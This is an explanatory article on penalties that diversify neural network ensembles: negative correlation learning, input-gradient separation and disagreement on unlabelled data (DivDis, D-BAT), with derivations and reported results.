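# Gradient and disagreement penalties for diversifying neural network ensembles, and when they fail

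## Neural network ensembles and penalties that push members apart

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, called its members, that work on the same task. When the task is to predict a number, such as the price of a house, the ensemble usually outputs the plain average of its members' predictions. For classification, each member outputs a probability for every class, and the ensemble averages these probabilities class by class. The most common type of neural network ensemble is the deep ensemble. Engineers train several copies of one network separately on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

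An average improves on its parts only if the parts make different errors. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) pointed out in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. If one network guesses too high and another too low, averaging them partly cancels their errors. Long-standing ways to make members differ include bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the data, and random forests, which also limit the features available to each decision tree. Neural networks allow a more direct method. They learn by adjusting their weights to reduce a training loss, which measures how bad their predictions are, and a designer can add a diversity penalty to that loss, a term that grows as members become more alike. Researchers disagree about whether such a penalty is worth using, and the dispute starts with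 how disagreement between members affects the ensemble's error.

### How disagreement enters the error

For squared error the relation is exact. Write t for the target, fᵢ for the prediction of member i, and f̄ for the average of the M members' predictions. The distance from a member to the target splits into the distance from the member to the average and the distance from the average to the target:

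fᵢ − t = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t)

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − t). Averaging over the members removes the cross term, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(f̄ − t)² = mean of (fᵢ − t)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)²

or, in words, ensemble error equals mean member error minus spread. Krogh and Vedelsby call the spread the ambiguity. It does not involve the target, so anyone with unlabelled inputs can estimate it.

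Suppose the target is 10 and two members predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. Their average prediction is 11, and each lies 3 away from it, so the spread is 3² = 9. The ensemble's error is 10 − 9 = 1, which matches the direct calculation, (11 − 10)². If the first member predicts 12 instead of 8, its squared error is still 4, but it now errs on the same side as the second. The mean member error stays at 10, the spread drops to 1, and the ensemble's error rises to 9.

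More spread does not always reduce the ensemble's error. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", but only on the condition that the members' own errors do not rise, which is hard to meet. If the two members predict 6 and 16 instead of 8 and 14, the spread rises from 9 to 25. The mean member error also rises by 16, from 10 to 26, so the ensemble's error stays at 1.

This coupling survives when one averages over all the training sets that the members might have seen. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, start from a decomposition that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996:

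expected ensemble error = (mean bias)² + (1/M) × mean variance + (1 − 1/M) × mean covariance

Bias is how far a member's typical prediction lies from the target, variance is how much its prediction changes from one training set to another, and covariance is how much two members' predictions move together. With zero covariance, averaging M members cuts the variance to 1/M of the members' average, and negative covariance cuts it further. Brown and colleagues then related these quantities to the simpler formula, which subtracts spread from mean member error. They added the members' average variance to the average squared distance between each member's typical prediction and the ensemble's, and found that this sum contributes equally to mean member error and to spread. The sum therefore cancels, so a method that raises spread by raising it does not reduce the ensemble's error.

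Classification has a counterpart. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct class. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, write the ensemble's loss as the average loss of the members minus a remainder, the Jensen gap:

Jensen gap = mean member loss − loss of the combined prediction

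For cross-entropy, the Jensen gap is never negative, and it is zero when all members make the same prediction. If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65. The averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, so the gap is 0.14. The gap for squared error also behaves this way, because it equals the spread.

The gap depends on how the members' outputs are combined. If a system averages the members' raw scores before turning them into probabilities, the gap equals the average divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and each member's, and does not depend on the correct label (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*). There is no such formula for a count of right and wrong answers, where the effect of disagreement depends on the labels, according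 to Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. They derive exact decompositions for a wide family of other losses, and conclude that diversity should be traded off against bias and variance rather than maximised.

### The penalised objective and negative correlation learning

Most of the methods at issue fit one template:

training loss = mean member loss + λ × similarity

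The similarity term can be any measure that increases as members become more alike. When the penalty weight λ is 0, the members train independently and form an ordinary deep ensemble. A larger λ penalizes similarity more strongly.

An early form of this template is negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, presented as a way to train all the networks at once, with a correlation penalty in each one's error function. Rosen had used a similar penalty in 1996, but trained the networks one after another. In Liu and Yao's version the penalty on member i multiplies its deviation from the average by the sum of the other members' deviations. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so this product is simply −(fᵢ − f̄)². The penalty falls as the member moves away from the average. Brown and colleagues showed that the resulting training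 signal for each member is, up to a constant factor,

(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

and training moves the prediction in the direction opposite to this signal.

The two members that predicted 8 and 14 for a target of 10 illustrate the effect of λ. At λ = 0 their signals are −2 and 4, so both predictions move towards the target. At λ = 1 both signals equal f̄ − t, which is 1, so both predictions fall. This brings the average down from 11 towards the target, but it moves the member at 8 further away. That member's signal changes sign at λ = 2/3. Below this value the penalty only slows the member's improvement, and above it the penalty makes its prediction worse.

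At λ = 1, then, the loss is the ensemble's error, and training treats the whole set as a single large network. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* identifies this as the reason the method tends to fit noise in the training data. Above λ = 1, training can lower the loss without limit by making both members' predictions worse. If the two members move apart symmetrically, to 8 − k and 14 + k, their average stays at 11 and the penalised loss is 1 + (1 − λ)(3 + k)², which keeps falling as k grows. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the loss is also unbounded below for a broad class of losses whenever the Jensen gap serves as the diversity term. Brown and colleagues had earlier derived a looser upper bound on λ of M/(M − 1), which is 2 for a pair of members and approaches 1 for large ensembles.

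Within those limits, the method could work well. On a data set of drug compounds, Brown and colleagues trained 12 networks of six hidden units each and got a test error of 0.587 with λ at about 0.92, against 0.769 for the same networks trained independently. On Boston house prices, however, bagging and boosting (which trains models in sequence, each concentrating on its predecessors' mistakes) both beat the method. The gains were largest for big ensembles of very simple networks and shrank as the individual networks grew, which matters for modern networks because they are far larger. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried the idea on language models with three measures of the difference between members. On out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different distribution than the training data, none of the three versions differed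 significantly from an ensemble that varied only the random seed.

### What a penalty compares, and on which inputs

The template does not define "similar". *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Suteu and Şerban, 2026) sorts methods by whether they act on members' outputs, internal features or weights. Penalties on input gradients form a further group. The choice of inputs matters as much, and a penalty can apply to the labelled training data, slightly perturbed copies of it, or unlabelled data from another source.

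Negative correlation learning penalizes members for making similar predictions on the training data, where they are also being trained to predict the same labels, so the penalty partly conflicts with accuracy. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, add that such penalties do not encourage members to differ where there is no data. They construct simple two-dimensional problems with gaps between clusters of training points, where two classifiers can agree on every training point but disagree completely in the gaps.

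One response is to compare members' predictions on other inputs. *Diversify and Disambiguate (2022)* adds to the labelled loss a penalty on the mutual information between members' predictions for unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Two members that always agree have high mutual information, but so do two that always give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, since either answer reveals the other. The penalty is meant to deal with spurious features, which predict the label in training but not in the new setting. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can score perfectly by detecting grass. Photographs of cows on beaches, even without labels, can separate a member that relies on the grass from one that relies on the animal.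 The method then selects the best member, for example by obtaining labels for some inputs on which the members disagree, so the average of their predictions does not need to be good.

A diversity penalty can also act on features, the internal activations from which a network's last layer computes its answer. *DICE* (Rame and Cord, 2021) trains members to reach the same answer from different features. It penalizes the estimated mutual information between two members' features given the class. Members can therefore share information about the class without penalty, but are penalized for sharing a background detail, which could make both fail on the same image.

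Comparing members' weights takes less computation because it needs no inputs, but weights can differ widely while predictions barely do. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, studied ensembles whose members are separate final layers on one shared, frozen network. Penalizing the squared cosine between members' weight vectors raised a measure of weight diversity from 0.037 to 0.981 on a scale of 0 to 1. Yet the variance of the members' predictions on familiar images was only 0.00005, against 0.0221 for a deep ensemble of the same size. Penalizing the members' activations instead of their weights brought the variance to 0.0093. Fully independent networks may not need a penalty. In tests on handwritten digits, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that the members of ordinary deep ensembles already differed substantially in both weights and predictions.

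The remaining group compares input gradients. An input gradient is the derivative of a model's output or loss with respect to its input. For an image, it measures how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect that output or loss. The gradient cosine is the cosine of the angle between two members' input gradients. It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If one member's output depends only on the left half of an image and another's only on the right half, their gradient cosine is 0.

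Ross and colleagues connect this geometry to statistical independence. Suppose a little random noise is added to an input, changing the outputs of two members. As the noise shrinks, the correlation between the two changes approaches the gradient cosine c, and their mutual information approaches −½ ln(1 − c²). This limit is 0 for orthogonal gradients, 0.83 when c is 0.9, and unbounded as the gradients become parallel or opposed. A penalty on c² therefore encourages independent responses to tiny perturbations, and it can do so at the training points without pushing the members to give different answers there. Attackers also use small perturbations to create adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies. An adversarial example made for one model often transfers, meaning that another model misclassifies it too. If it transferred between all the members, the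 whole ensemble would fail.

This work has led to three views. Supporters of gradient separation think members should be sensitive to different changes in the input, so that they extrapolate differently and an attack on one is less likely to transfer to the rest. Supporters of disagreement on unlabelled inputs argue that training labels often do not distinguish an intended feature from a spurious one, so members should make different or independent predictions on inputs where the two features imply different labels. Sceptics of both think the best ensemble is made of the strongest available networks, trained independently, and cite Abe and colleagues' finding that penalties on predictions can harm ensembles of large networks.

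## The case for separating members' input gradients

If one network recognises cows by the animal and another by the grass behind it, slightly darkening the grass would affect only the second. Supporters of gradient separation generalise from such cases that models relying on different features respond to different small changes in the input, so their input gradients should point in different directions. They hope the reverse also holds, so that penalising aligned gradients will lead members to use different features.

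Ordinary training rarely produces such a set of models. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) built a data set with eight input variables and four rules, each using its own two variables. All four rules gave the same label on every training example. Logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks each learned a blend of the rules. The logistic regression reached 99% accuracy on the training data but only 49% to 75% on four test sets that each followed a single rule. Four networks trained with a penalty on similar gradients came close to recovering the four rules, one per network.

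A linear approximation near a training point x₀ shows why such a penalty need not make members disagree on the training data:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀)

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) that the training labels push every member toward the same output at a training input x₀ but don't constrain its gradient there. Members with different gradients can therefore agree at x₀ and diverge as the input moves away from it.

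### From small perturbations to a squared cosine

Ross and colleagues call two functions f and g locally independent at a point if f does not change when the input moves a tiny distance in the direction that increases g fastest. That direction is ∇g, and a small step ε∇g changes f by about ε∇f·∇g, which is zero exactly when the gradients are orthogonal.

The formula that links the gradient cosine to mutual information leads to the same condition. To derive it, add a noise vector n to the input, with independent Gaussian components of variance σ². When σ is small, the two outputs change by

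Δf ≈ ∇f·n and Δg ≈ ∇g·n

The components of n are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so

Cov(Δf, Δg) = σ²∇f·∇g

Var(Δf) = σ²|∇f|² and Var(Δg) = σ²|∇g|²

Correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. The σ² cancels, leaving

correlation = ∇f·∇g / (|∇f||∇g|) = c

which is the gradient cosine. Both changes are weighted sums of the same Gaussian noise, so they are jointly Gaussian, and for such a pair the correlation determines the mutual information. It equals the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

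mutual information = ½ ln [Var(Δf)Var(Δg) / (Var(Δf)Var(Δg) − Cov(Δf, Δg)²)] = −½ ln(1 − c²)

At c = 0.5 this is −½ ln 0.75, or 0.14 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), about a sixth of the 0.83 nats at c = 0.9. The sign of c makes no difference.

Ross and colleagues turn this into a penalty by adding the squared cosine, averaged over the training points, for every pair of members:

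training loss = sum of member losses + λ × sum over pairs of mean c²

The squared cosine increases with the mutual information but never exceeds 1. It is smallest when the cosine is 0, so penalizing it makes independence the goal. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019), which uses gradient separation as a defence against attacks, penalizes the signed cosine instead, so its ideal for two members is a cosine of −1.

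### Tests on shifted data

The clearest comparison with negative correlation learning comes from Ross and colleagues' tests on two-dimensional problems with gaps between clusters of training points. Independently trained pairs of networks drew almost identical decision boundaries. The gradient penalty put the boundaries at right angles to each other but slightly reduced accuracy on one data set. Negative correlation learning had no visible effect at low λ, and from λ = 2 it reduced one member to random guessing. At the largest λ between 1 and 2 that kept both members at least 90% accurate, negative correlation learning shifted the boundaries only within the region that the training data covered.

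In these tests, only a narrow range of λ was useful because the penalty on training predictions conflicted with accuracy. A gradient penalty can in principle avoid this conflict if the data allow several accurate rules.

On real data, the advantage of the gradient penalty depended on how far the test data had shifted from the training data. Ross and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on five standard classification data sets and measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With an ordinary random split into training and test data, the gradient penalty gave at most a modest gain over independent training. The largest gain was on ionosphere, a set of radar readings, where AUC was 0.98 against 0.95. In a harder test, they trained on the half of the examples nearest the centre of the data and tested on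 the outer half. AUC on ionosphere was then 0.96 with the gradient penalty, 0.90 with negative correlation learning and 0.87 with independent training. On mushroom classification, the scores were 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. On the other three data sets, the gradient penalty and independent training scored within 0.01 of each other.

The researchers selected λ and the number of members using validation examples that also came from the outer half, which helped all the methods here. Someone who does not know how the data will shift cannot choose settings this way.

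A study on predicting in-hospital deaths among intensive care patients suggests that scarce data is the other condition that favours the penalty. With the full data set of about a million records, the gradient penalty scored 0.750, the same as independent training, and validation selected the smallest λ tested. With only 1,000 training records, the penalty scored 0.711, against 0.697 for negative correlation learning and 0.684 for independent training. Ross and colleagues argue that more rules fit the data when data sets are small or selectively sampled, and that independently trained networks tend to learn the same one.

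The separated members also made some medical sense. Ordinary networks had learned that high creatinine slightly lowers the risk of death, which puzzled two intensive care doctors, because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. The networks relied instead on blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney failure. When the researchers trained two members with the penalty, one linked high creatinine to a higher risk. We would expect this sort of division into separate features if the argument is right, but the evidence is one case and the judgement of two doctors.

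### One training step and its cost

For an ensemble of M members, a training step with the squared-cosine penalty goes as follows:

1. Run the same batch of examples through every member and compute the ordinary losses.
2. Differentiate each member's output with respect to the input, which gives M input gradients for every example.
3. Compute the cosine for each of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs, square it, average over the batch and multiply by λ.
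4. Add the result to the ordinary losses, differentiate the total with respect to all the members' weights, and update the weights.

The last step needs second derivatives, because the penalty depends on input gradients, which are already derivatives, and the update depends on how those gradients change with the weights. Backpropagating through the calculation of the input gradients gives the combination of second derivatives that the update needs, without building a full table of them for every pair of input and weight. Linear models avoid this extra pass, because if f(x) = w·x, the input gradient is w and the penalty compares the members' weights directly. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, used this shortcut for linear classifiers on top of a fixed network.

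The squared cosine also affects how strongly the penalty pushes two gradients apart. If θ is the angle between them, cos²θ changes with θ at the rate −sin 2θ, so the push is strongest at 45 degrees and vanishes at both 90 degrees, where the gradients are orthogonal, and 0 degrees, where they point the same way. Two identical members would get no push apart, so members need different starting weights.

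The network's activation function, which transforms each unit's input, can also keep the penalty from working. The common ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so many entries of the input gradient are zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that this deprives the penalty of a training signal, and switched to leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. Ross and colleagues trained with ReLU, but got more consistent results on their synthetic problems with softplus, a smoothed version of it. S-shaped functions such as tanh gave inconsistent results.

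Estimates of the extra training time vary with the network. Ross and colleagues' small networks took about 1.5 times as long to train as independent ones. In *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023) estimate a factor of about three for a related method that repels members' gradients from one another. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through each network. Their method adds another forward and backward pass for the input gradients, and a further backward pass to differentiate the penalty. With ten ResNet-18 image classifiers, one run through the training data took 101 seconds, compared with 31 for a deep ensemble. To save time, they suggest applying the penalty to only part of each batch, or only in some rounds of training.

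The number of network passes grows in proportion to the number of members, but the number of pairs grows faster, from 45 for 10 members to 4,560 for 96. Each pair needs only one dot product between vectors as long as the input, so for large networks the passes still take most of the computation. An engineer can train the members of a deep ensemble one at a time or on separate machines, but the penalty requires coordination because it needs every member's gradient for the same batch at the same time.

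To reduce computation, all members can share one network that extracts features from the input, with the penalty applied only to small classifiers on top. Teney and colleagues ran all their 2021 experiments this way or on very small networks, using a single laptop. The shared network has to stay fixed because, as Teney and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper, a network that the penalty could change might copy the same feature into several channels. Each classifier could then use its own copy, making their gradients orthogonal without adding diversity. The calculation works for any kind of input, including an action that a reinforcement learning agent is considering.

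### Finding features that ordinary training ignores

Ross and colleagues used small networks and data sets with few variables. Teney and colleagues applied the idea to images, with the different aim of countering simplicity bias. This is the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label and ignore harder ones that predict it equally well. If the simple feature is spurious, the network fails when the data shift. They therefore train many models that rely on different features, then pick the one that works in the new setting.

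The penalty in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* is the dot product of two members' gradients, ∇f·∇g, summed over all pairs and training points. Each gradient is taken from the member's highest-scoring class. Unlike the squared cosine, the dot product can be negative, so opposed gradients lower the loss. It also depends on the gradients' lengths, so training can reduce a positive dot product by shrinking them. The supplement reports that cosine distances did no better and that normalising the gradients did not work. Training the members one after another also failed, because each new member used another pixel of the same digit.

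The main test uses collages of four small pictures, each from a different data set. One shows a handwritten 0 or 1 (MNIST), one a 0 or 1 from a photographed house number (SVHN), one a pullover or a coat (Fashion-MNIST), and one a car or a truck (CIFAR-10). In the training data, all four pictures match the label (a complete spurious correlation), so the labels cannot show which picture matters. In each of the four test sets, only one picture still matches the label, and a model that ignores that picture scores about 50%.

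| Models trained | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, no penalty | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| 8, with penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| 16, with penalty | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 72.9 |
| 32, with penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| 64, with penalty | 95.5 | 80.9 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 77.0 |
| 96, with penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
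| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

Each entry is the percentage accuracy of the best model in the collection on that test set, averaged over five runs. For the upper bound, the researchers trained the same network on collages in which only the relevant picture predicted the label.

Without the penalty, all 32 models relied on the handwritten digit, even though each had a different random seed. This is strong evidence against relying on random seeds for diversity when one feature is much easier to learn than the rest. Picking the best of many models on the test data also can't by itself explain the method's results in the table, because the same selection gave no benefit without the penalty.

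Accuracy mostly rises with the number of models, but the average falls from 73.7 to 72.9 between 8 and 16 models. Almost all of the fall comes from house numbers, where accuracy drops by 10 points, but rises on clothes and vehicles. The supplement attributes the fall to noise in the evaluation because it lies within the spread between runs. This is plausible, since the standard deviation for house numbers with 16 models was 10.3 points, but five runs are too few to confirm it.

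The result for eight models is less stable than it appears in the table. When Teney and colleagues tested the dot-product penalty again in 2022, eight models averaged only 64.2, barely above the figure for no penalty. The set-up differed slightly, since the upper bound was 85.5 instead of 83.9. With 128 models the average was 79.2, in line with the earlier results, so the method seems to need a large collection of models to be reliable.

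Someone has to choose one model from these collections, rather than average them all as in a usual ensemble, using labelled examples from the new setting or expert knowledge about which features should matter. In the 32-model collection, the best model for house numbers scored 79% on them and 51% to 52% on the other three test sets. When such specialists are averaged, the many that rely on irrelevant pictures outweigh the few that do not, and in the 2022 experiments simple averaging failed completely on the collages.

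The gains on photographs were smaller. In one data set, the task is to identify the activity in a picture. The training images show each activity in a typical place, such as climbing on rock faces, and the test images show it elsewhere, such as on ice. With 64 classifiers on a fixed ResNet-50, the penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1% and the averaged ensemble's from 63.1% to 66.1%. But a penalty on the size of each model's own gradient, which involves no comparison between models, brought the best model to 67.0% and the ensemble to 64.5%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from smaller gradients. Teney and colleagues chose λ for every method on the shifted test set, so all these figures are optimistic.

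### When orthogonal gradients do not mean different features

The argument holds only if orthogonal gradients imply different features, and often they don't. For example, f = x + y and g = x − y both depend on x and y, but their gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal everywhere.

Local independence does not guarantee independence over larger distances. For example, let f = x + y and g = x − y, where x and y both lie between 0 and 1. If f equals 2, then x and y must both be 1, so g must be 0, and knowing f reveals g. Ross and colleagues gave examples of this kind in 2018. The problem is worse for curved functions, because a penalty at the training points does not control the gradients farther away.

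The cosine also depends on the units of the inputs. If y is a length recorded in centimetres instead of metres, the same two functions have gradients (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), with a cosine of 0.9998. The functions are unchanged, but the penalty now treats them as near copies. The usual remedy for tables of measurements is to rescale every variable to the same spread. The right scale is less clear for images. Trinh and colleagues got 78.0% accuracy on corrupted images when their method weighted all pixels equally, and 80.5% when it gave more weight to the directions in which the training images vary most.

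Finally, suppose y is a pixel at the edge of the image that is always black, so y = 0. Then f and g give identical outputs on every real image, although their gradients are still orthogonal. Ross and colleagues saw this with handwritten digits, where networks satisfied the penalty by having very large gradients on pixels that never change. They also describe members that use alternate pixels of an image. These members share no pixels, so their gradient cosine is 0, but they detect the same object because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal in most photographs. Yunis found a similar problem with a different technique, which forces vectors to be orthogonal during training. The resulting members' internal representations were about as similar as those of members that differed only in their starting weights.

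High-dimensional inputs make such solutions easy to find. The cosine between two random directions in a space of D dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√D, which is 0.003 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that separately trained image classifiers already have almost orthogonal gradients on most images, although adversarial examples still transfer between them. In Ross and colleagues' tests on tabular data, by contrast, the squared cosine between independently trained members was usually close to 1, so the penalty had plenty of alignment to remove. This difference may explain why their method did little for a standard image task. When Trinh and colleagues applied it to ten ResNet-18 networks, accuracy was 96.4% on clean images and 78.2% on corrupted ones, against 96.3% and 78.1% for a deep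 ensemble.

Input gradients also may not show which features a network uses. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images from two blocks, one with a digit that determines the label and one with a fixed pattern that carries no information. The digit could be in either block. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, apparently because the digit appears in the other block in other images. The gradients of networks trained to resist adversarial examples highlighted only the digit. A penalty on ordinary networks may therefore separate gradients that are a poor guide to the features those networks use.

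The most developed remedy is to discourage sensitivity to changes that real images never undergo. In 2022 Teney and colleagues used unlabelled examples to model how the images vary, then added a second penalty on the part of each gradient that points outside this range of variation. On the collages, eight models with the squared-cosine penalty alone averaged 63.0%, and 1,024 models reached only 71.9%. Adding the second penalty brought eight models to 76.2%. The researchers then switched both penalties off and trained each model further on the pixels to which it was most sensitive, which raised the average to 84.8%, close to the upper bound of 85.5%. They estimated that the images varied in about 24 independent ways, and the method broke down beyond 24 models.

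The gradient penalty also worked on real data, where the task was to detect tumours in tissue images from hospitals absent from the training set. The best of 12 linear classifiers scored 68.4% with ordinary training and 74.6% with the penalty. Comparing gradients only along directions of realistic variation raised this to 81.6%. Choosing the best classifier again relied on test labels, but accuracy on 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000) predicted accuracy on the whole set almost perfectly.

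The original penalty needs only the training data, whereas this version also uses unlabelled images. For the collages, these included the test sets, which contain combinations of pictures that never occur together in training. Models that rely on different pictures give different answers on these combinations, so a penalty could compare the members' predictions there directly.

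## The case for making members disagree on unlabelled inputs

Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network trained on such images can score well by detecting the drain, and then miss the disease in patients who have not yet been treated. *Diversify and Disambiguate* uses this case to show how training data can fail to specify what the designer wants.

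Suppose every diseased lung in the training data has a chest drain and no healthy lung does. More images of the same kind, or a held-out validation set, would not show whether to rely on the disease or the drain, because a rule based on either would fit them too.

Supporters of disagreement therefore wait to choose a member until they have members that make different predictions on unlabelled inputs, such as X-rays of untreated patients. Labels are most useful on inputs where the members differ, so a handful of labels is often enough to choose one member.

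This approach relies on the network finding sensible alternatives to the first rule. With two classes, n unlabelled inputs can be labelled in 2ⁿ ways, and a large network could produce almost any of these labellings while still fitting the training labels. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) assume that the intended rule is among the few simplest that fit, even if it is not the simplest. A member that cannot reuse the first rule should then learn the next simplest one.

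### DivDis: heads with independent predictions

The method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, called DivDis, uses one shared network that extracts features and several heads, which are small final layers that each turn the features into class probabilities. The heads are the members. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run a labelled batch from the training data and an unlabelled batch from the new setting through the shared network and all the heads.
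2. Compute each head's cross-entropy on the labelled batch.
3. Compute the mutual information between every pair of heads' predictions on the unlabelled batch, and multiply it by λ.
4. Compare each head's average prediction on the unlabelled batch with the class frequencies that the designer expects, usually those of the training labels. Add a second weighted penalty for the difference.
5. Update the shared network and the heads to reduce the total.

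A training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, mostly because the network processes two batches. On a simple two-dimensional problem, both heads first learned the ordinary solution, and their decision boundaries separated only after about 100 steps.

To compute the mutual information between heads A and B, the program makes a small table for each unlabelled input. The cell for classes a and b holds A's probability for a times B's probability for b. Averaging these tables over the batch gives the joint prediction table J. Its row sums are A's average prediction and its column sums are B's. Then

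mutual information = sum over a and b of J(a, b) ln [J(a, b) / (A(a)B(b))]

Take a batch of four photographs: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. Head A classifies by the animal and head B by the background, both with complete certainty. Each combination of answers occurs once:

| | B predicts cow | B predicts camel |
|---|---|---|
| A predicts cow | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A predicts camel | 1/4 | 1/4 |

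Every cell equals ½ × ½, so every logarithm is zero, and the mutual information is zero too. If B copied A, the two diagonal cells would hold ½ and the others 0, and the mutual information would be 2 × ½ ln(½ / ¼) = ln 2, or 0.69. If B always gave the opposite answer to A, the other two cells would hold ½ instead, and the mutual information would still be ln 2.

The mutual information is only meaningful for a batch. For a single input, J is exactly the product of the two heads' probabilities, so the mutual information is zero whatever they predict. Pagliardini and colleagues criticize the method for this, because a small batch gives a poor estimate.

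A head could also reduce the mutual information to zero by predicting "cow" for every unlabelled image, because a constant answer carries no information about any other head's answers. The class-frequency term in step 4 discourages this. If the designer expects equal numbers of cows and camels, a head that always predicts "cow" incurs a penalty of ln 2.

### Choosing a head

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. When two heads predict different classes in a two-class problem, exactly one is correct, so the label always helps choose between them.

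Labelling random inputs also works but wastes labels on cases where the heads agree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* derives a number of random labels that is enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For two heads and a 5% chance of failure, a gap of 50 percentage points requires about 35 labels, and a gap of 10 points requires about 880. The method is therefore cheap when the heads have learned very different rules, and expensive when they are close, although a wrong choice then costs less.

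A person can sometimes choose between the heads without any new labels. When images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, heat maps showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Anyone who knew the task was to recognise vehicles could pick the second head by looking at the heat maps for a single training image.

### D-BAT: opposite predictions

Pagliardini and colleagues reached a similar method from a worst-case argument. They assume that some rule is correct in both the training data and the new setting. Call the first trained model h₁. Its error on the new inputs is the rate at which it disagrees with that correct rule. Nobody knows the correct rule, but it is one of the rules that fit the training labels, so

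error of h₁ ≤ the largest disagreement between h₁ and any rule that fits the labels

They approximate the right-hand side by training a second model, h₂, to fit the labels and disagree with h₁ as much as possible on unlabelled inputs. In a two-class task, if h₁ is wrong on an input and h₂ disagrees with it, h₂ is right.

The method, D-BAT (short for diversity-by-disagreement training), trains separate networks one after another. It trains h₁ in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then trains h₂ on the labelled loss plus λ times a penalty on each unlabelled input:

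−ln [p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)]

Here pᵢ(c) is the probability that hᵢ gives to class c. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two models' answers differ if we draw each answer at random from its model's probabilities. If h₁ is certain of class 0, the penalty reduces to −ln p₂(1), which is the cross-entropy for the label 1. D-BAT then trains h₂ on h₁'s answers with the labels flipped. If h₁ gives each class a probability of ½, the expression in brackets equals ½ whatever h₂ predicts, so the penalty has no effect on h₂ for that input.

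With more than two classes, D-BAT treats one model's predicted class as one option and groups all other classes into a second, so the models only have to predict different classes to disagree. Each additional member has to disagree with all the earlier ones.

Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both models at once was unstable. It also tended to produce two fairly complicated rules and lose the simplest one, which might have been the right one. Training in sequence guarantees that the ordinary model stays in the collection, whereas DivDis does not, because it applies the penalty to all its heads from the start.

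### Should members differ on half the inputs or on all of them?

The two penalties have different optima. Suppose a batch contains two classes and each head predicts each class half the time. If the heads differ on a share d of the inputs and are certain of their answers, their mutual information is

ln 2 + d ln d + (1 − d) ln(1 − d)

D-BAT's penalty is infinite when two models agree with complete certainty, so its column below uses a probability of 0.9 for each model's predicted class.

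| Share of inputs on which the members differ | Mutual information | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| ¼ | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| ½ | 0 | 0.96 |
| ¾ | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

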